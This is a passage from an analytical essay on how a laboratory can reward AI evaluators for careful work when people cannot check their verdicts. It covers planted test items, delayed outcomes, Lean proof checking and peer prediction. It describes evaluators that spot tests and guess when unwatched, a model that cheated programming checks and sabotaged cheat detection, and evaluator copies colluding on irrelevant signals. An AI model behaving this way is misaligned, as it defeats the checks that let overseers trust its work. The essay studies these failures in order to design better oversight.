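An AI evaluator can probably tell quite well which of its verdicts people can check, because that depends on the work itself. A short function with a clear specification is easier to check than a new training method. A laboratory could make this harder to tell by keeping old verdicts and checking them when better tools allow it, since no evaluator can be sure what people will be able to check in two years. But a penalty applied two years later may have no effect.

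A trained model might apply the habits it learned on checkable work to everything it does, rather than weighing the risk on each item as an employee would, which is what the argument so far assumes. There is some evidence for this. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Similarly, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) found that evaluator models that had learned to score solutions to easier mathematics problems could also help pick out good solutions to harder ones.

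These results are encouraging, but the researchers had to know the answers to the hard questions to measure success, so the questions were not beyond human experts. The models also had no particular reason to treat easy and hard questions differently.

Bad behavior can carry over too. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that after a model learned to cheat the automatic checks on programming tasks, it also behaved worse in other settings and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect such cheating. A laboratory that relies on carry-over therefore needs very good checks on its checkable work.

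### Planting items with known answers

A laboratory can also mix in items it already has answers to, check the evaluator's responses against the known answers instead of an expert's verdict, and penalise the evaluator for errors.

The laboratory can get planted items with known answers by reusing old cases in which the truth has since come out, or by inserting a flaw into sound code. It can also construct a problem backwards from its answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. Because the answers are already known, planted items can be harder than anything an expert could solve or check unaided, which is an important advantage over inspecting only what she understands.

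Checks with planted items assume that the evaluator cannot distinguish those items from ordinary work, rather than that the inspector is competent. Suppose a tenth of all items are planted, and the evaluator suspects 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. Only 1.2 percent of the items it doesn't suspect are planted, so the reward needed to keep it careful on unsuspected items is about 87 instead of 10.

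With a smaller reward, the inspector would be careful only when it suspected an item was planted, and would guess otherwise. If careful work is right 95 percent of the time and guessing is right half the time, it would score about 90 percent on the planted items, the only score the laboratory would see, and 52 percent on the rest.

AI models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Human judges did better, but newer models may well have caught up.

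The safest planted items are probably real pieces of incoming work with a very small change. Even then, an inserted bug reflects someone's idea of what bugs look like, and natural bugs may look different. Old cases have another weakness, because the evaluator may have read about them in training. If the laboratory penalises the evaluator straight after each planted item, the evaluator can also gradually learn what such items have in common.

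The stored answers may also be wrong, as the faults in expert answer keys show. Items with an inserted flaw are less affected, because they are still flawed if they contain a second flaw that nobody noticed. But if an item the laboratory believes to be sound has a real flaw, an evaluator that finds it loses its reward. The laboratory still has to include items it believes to be sound, because without them an evaluator that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

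A laboratory needs fewer planted items if it uses them on only a few evaluators. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) describes a scheme by Naman Goel and Boi Faltings that uses "golden tasks", whose answers are known, to motivate a small group of graders. The group's reports on ordinary tasks then serve as the standard for everyone else. But the scheme relies on graders following the same strategy for all tasks, and a grader who can spot the golden tasks has no reason to do that.

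### Waiting for outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a verdict was right. If an evaluator passes code that later loses customers' data, the laboratory can penalise the evaluator even if nobody understood the code at the time. This works only if mistakes eventually become visible and somebody can trace them to the verdict.

An outcome can be an unreliable check on a verdict and still provide a strong incentive. Suppose flawed code causes a visible failure within a year 20 percent of the time, and sound code gets blamed for a failure 2 percent of the time. Then *β* is 0.8, *α* is 0.02 and *J* is only 0.18. But every verdict gets tested by its outcome, so *p* is 1 and *p·J* is also 0.18. For a perfect expert who inspects one verdict in ten, *p·J* is only 0.10.

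This comparison is between an evaluator that always works and one that never does. A moderate decline in care is much harder to detect from outcomes, because chance can obscure it. Suppose 1 percent of the code that a careful evaluator passes is flawed, compared with 5 percent for a less careful one. With the same failure rates, 2.2 percent of the first evaluator's passes and 2.9 percent of the second's would lead to a failure. Telling the two apart with 95 percent reliability would take about 5,000 verdicts, each followed for a year.

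By then, the laboratory will probably have replaced both evaluators. An employer can withhold part of an employee's pay until the results are in, but a laboratory has no similar way to penalize an AI model it no longer uses. It can still use the outcomes to help train the model's successors. In research, though, Ouchi's estimate that a discovery may take decades to appreciate suggests that the outcomes could come too late even for that.

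Outcomes also provide little evidence about rejected work, because code that nobody releases cannot fail in use. An evaluator that rejects everything doubtful will never be blamed for an accident, and its false alarms will go undetected. The laboratory could release a random sample of the rejected code to find out how much of it was sound, but this is unwise if the code might be dangerous.

Some failures also do irreversible harm, so withholding a reward afterwards is not enough. A laboratory can expose many failures earlier, and limit the damage they do, by first releasing code to a few users or running it in an isolated test environment. These steps don't reveal flaws that appear only at full scale, or code that behaves well until it leaves the test environment.

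### Proof checkers and the 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the expert's verdict. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof as steps so small that a program can check each one by fixed rules. If the program accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no assumptions, the stated theorem follows from the standard axioms. This check is narrow, but it comes very close to the perfect inspection that the economic models assume. It is also practical for a laboratory to check every proof this way, and a persuasive explanation doesn't make the program more likely to accept a faulty one.

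A large test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a collection of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with Lean proofs for many of them.

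OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

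More than half of the main results still depend on human checking. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent had a Lean proof. Other counts differ, perhaps because they cover different things or dates. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative as saying that about half were released without full verification.

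Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

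Even with a Lean proof, a person has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists, and the contractor proves that the program's output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so Lean would accept the proof. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Rewarding an AI system for every accepted proof encourages it to find such gaps.

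*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes how outsiders could check the Lean proof that OpenAI published on 8 September for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. They had to compile the code in a clean environment, look through its imports and axioms, and confirm that its statements matched the official problem. As of 20 September, the essay's author had found no announcement of such a check by anyone outside the company.

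Even specialists can find it hard to check that a formal proof matches the official problem. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They were satisfied and accepted the result, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

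*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. It quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties. The objection is about what the theorem means, so it would stand even if every line of the code were correct. Another post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says the committee's assessments of the Yang-Mills proof mainly checked that the code matches the written claims. Such a check is useful, but it cannot establish whether those claims answer the official question.

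A Lean proof may also fail to support the paper it comes with. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*. The chatbot silently used the correct factors, *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*, and returned a Lean proof that compiled. The theorem was true, but anyone who treated the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted a faulty argument.

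This happens because an AI system can keep revising the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. At one point, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. At another, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

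Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about the worst case, so it is little evidence of how often an ordinary theorem is ambiguous. Some famous problems have short statements on which mathematicians agree. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers within a day or so. According to the article, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This assumes that the code states the hypothesis correctly, but checking that is a much smaller task than checking 17 million lines.

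Giving a referee fewer items to judge can greatly reduce wrongful objections. The referee who would wrongly object to about 63 percent of flawless 1,000-step proofs would do so only 1 percent of the time if she had ten definitions to judge.

Writing formal proofs is also getting much easier. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that the company said in November that the same work now takes 30 hours. A startup, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so. But Meta's earlier attempt to formalise 26 textbooks contained many errors, so somebody still has to check what such projects produce.

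The share of mathematics that a computer can check is growing quickly. It is less clear how much this helps with an AI evaluator's other verdicts, because many of them depend on requirements that nobody can yet state formally.

### Rewarding agreement between evaluators

The easiest substitute for an expert's verdict is to compare evaluators with one another. If two evaluators examine the same code and both earn a reward when they agree, each has a good chance of matching the other by working honestly, and no expert has to check the code. Economists call this peer prediction. It assumes that honest work is the easiest way for evaluators to agree, or at least the way that earns them the most.

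*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why this assumption is weak. Students who grade an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance. These features may be unrelated to its quality, but everyone sees the same ones, so students who grade by them will agree without reading the essay. AI evaluators could likewise agree by judging code on its file names or comments.

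More sophisticated schemes subtract the agreement one would expect by chance, which they estimate by comparing the evaluators' verdicts on different items. Suppose half of all code is good and careful evaluators are independently right 90 percent of the time:

| What both evaluators do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the code carefully | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
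| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Pass code if its file name has an even number of letters | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The correction, which assumes that half of all file names have an even number of letters, removes the reward for passing everything. But counting the letters in file names still earns a higher reward than careful work and takes almost no effort.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that pays three or more evaluators based only on their reports and doesn't require the designer to know the statistical pattern of honest reports. Under any such scheme, in some situations all the evaluators do better by reporting something irrelevant but easy to observe than by being honest.

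The proof relies on rewards depending only on reports. Two signals with the same statistical pattern must therefore earn the same reward. Suppose an irrelevant signal has the same pattern as the honest one but takes no effort to observe. If everyone reports the irrelevant signal, they earn the same reward as they would for honest reports, without the effort. Honesty can still be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it, but everyone would prefer the equilibrium in which they all report the irrelevant signal.

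The theorem doesn't show that evaluators will find the lazy equilibrium. Gao and colleagues describe mixed results from the experiments with people. Participants reported truthfully in some and settled on uninformative answers in another. AI evaluators may coordinate more easily if they are copies of one model, since they are likely to notice the same irrelevant features without communicating.

### Why spot checks do better alone

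Gao and colleagues studied hybrids of the two methods, in which the expert checks a few verdicts and the evaluators check each other on the rest. They compared these with plain spot checks, in which an unchecked evaluator receives a fixed reward. None of the hybrids they studied saved expert time, because each needed at least as many trusted reports as plain spot checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone.

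For example, suppose an expert agrees with a careful evaluator 77 percent of the time and with one who guesses 50 percent of the time. A reward of 37, combined with plain spot checks on one verdict in ten, could then make it worthwhile for the evaluator to be careful.

Now suppose that on unchecked items the evaluator earns 37 for agreeing with another evaluator. If all evaluators are lazy and use the same irrelevant signal, they agree every time, while careful evaluators, each right 95 percent of the time, agree only 90.5 percent of the time. The expert would have to check 33 percent of the verdicts for careful evaluators to earn as much as lazy ones after the cost of their effort. To make a single evaluator abandon the lazy group, the expert would have to check 68 percent, because that evaluator's careful verdicts would match the others' only half the time. Evaluators are paid for agreeing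 even when their shared signal is irrelevant, so the spot checks have to outweigh that payment as well as the cost of effort.

Plain spot checks also give a stronger guarantee, because each evaluator does best by being honest whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues report that a similar system worked well over three years in a large university class. The tree of graders devised by de Alfaro and colleagues also avoids the lazy equilibrium, as long as graders know their level.

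The expert can save more time by varying the inspection rate with the verdict, as Zarkoob and colleagues show. In their model, graders earn a reward only when a check finds that they agree with a teaching assistant. Suppose 80 percent of the code is good, the evaluator and the expert are each right 90 percent of the time, and careful work takes effort worth 2 percent of the reward. An evaluator that passes everything agrees with the expert 74 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a careful one. At a single fixed rate, the expert has to check 25 percent of the evaluator's verdicts to make careful work worth the effort.

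If she instead checks about 14 percent of rejections and 5 percent of passes, careful work is still worthwhile, and she checks only 7.5 percent of verdicts overall. Rejections are rarer, so paying for them more often makes passing everything less attractive. She must then sometimes leave a verdict unchecked even when she already has her own opinion on the item, because using it would reduce the difference between the two checking rates.

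All of these savings depend on the trusted report, which Gao and colleagues allow to be noisy but require to be unbiased. They also assume that an evaluator that knows it faces a check would rather do the work than rely on the low-effort signal. This assumption fails if the expert tends to pass code with tidy comments, because tidiness then predicts her verdict.

### Consistency checks on language models

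A laboratory can also check whether an evaluator's answers are consistent. If the evaluator passes a piece of code and then rejects the same code with different variable names, at least one verdict is wrong, and the laboratory can tell this without knowing which. This works well for random errors. An evaluator that errs independently 10 percent of the time will contradict itself on 18 percent of such pairs. But if its errors come from a fixed misunderstanding, it will make the same mistake both times and the check will miss it.

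Consistency can still be a useful early sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' predictions about future events were logically consistent, for instance whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one. Models with more consistent predictions also tended to prove more accurate. Such a check might therefore help evaluators judge forecasts before the outcomes are known, at least until developers start training models to pass it.

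*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further by using consistency for training. The method searches for a set of answers that fit together and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On some tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. It failed when the researchers wanted the model to prefer poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference that the model had no basis for singling out.

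That failure resembles the problem Gao and colleagues describe. A search for consistent answers finds whichever pattern is most prominent in the model. On school mathematics, that pattern is apparently the truth. On questions that experts systematically get wrong, the answers an expert would give also form a consistent pattern, and the method cannot distinguish it from the truth.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction itself to language models. They reward a model's answers for how well they help predict other models' answers. In one experiment, this reward restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately harmful training, even though a much smaller model calculated the reward. This suggests that honest answers can be the easiest to predict in practice. But the experiment started with a model that others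 had made untruthful, and it leaves open whether many capable evaluators, trained together for a long time, would settle on an easier signal than the truth.
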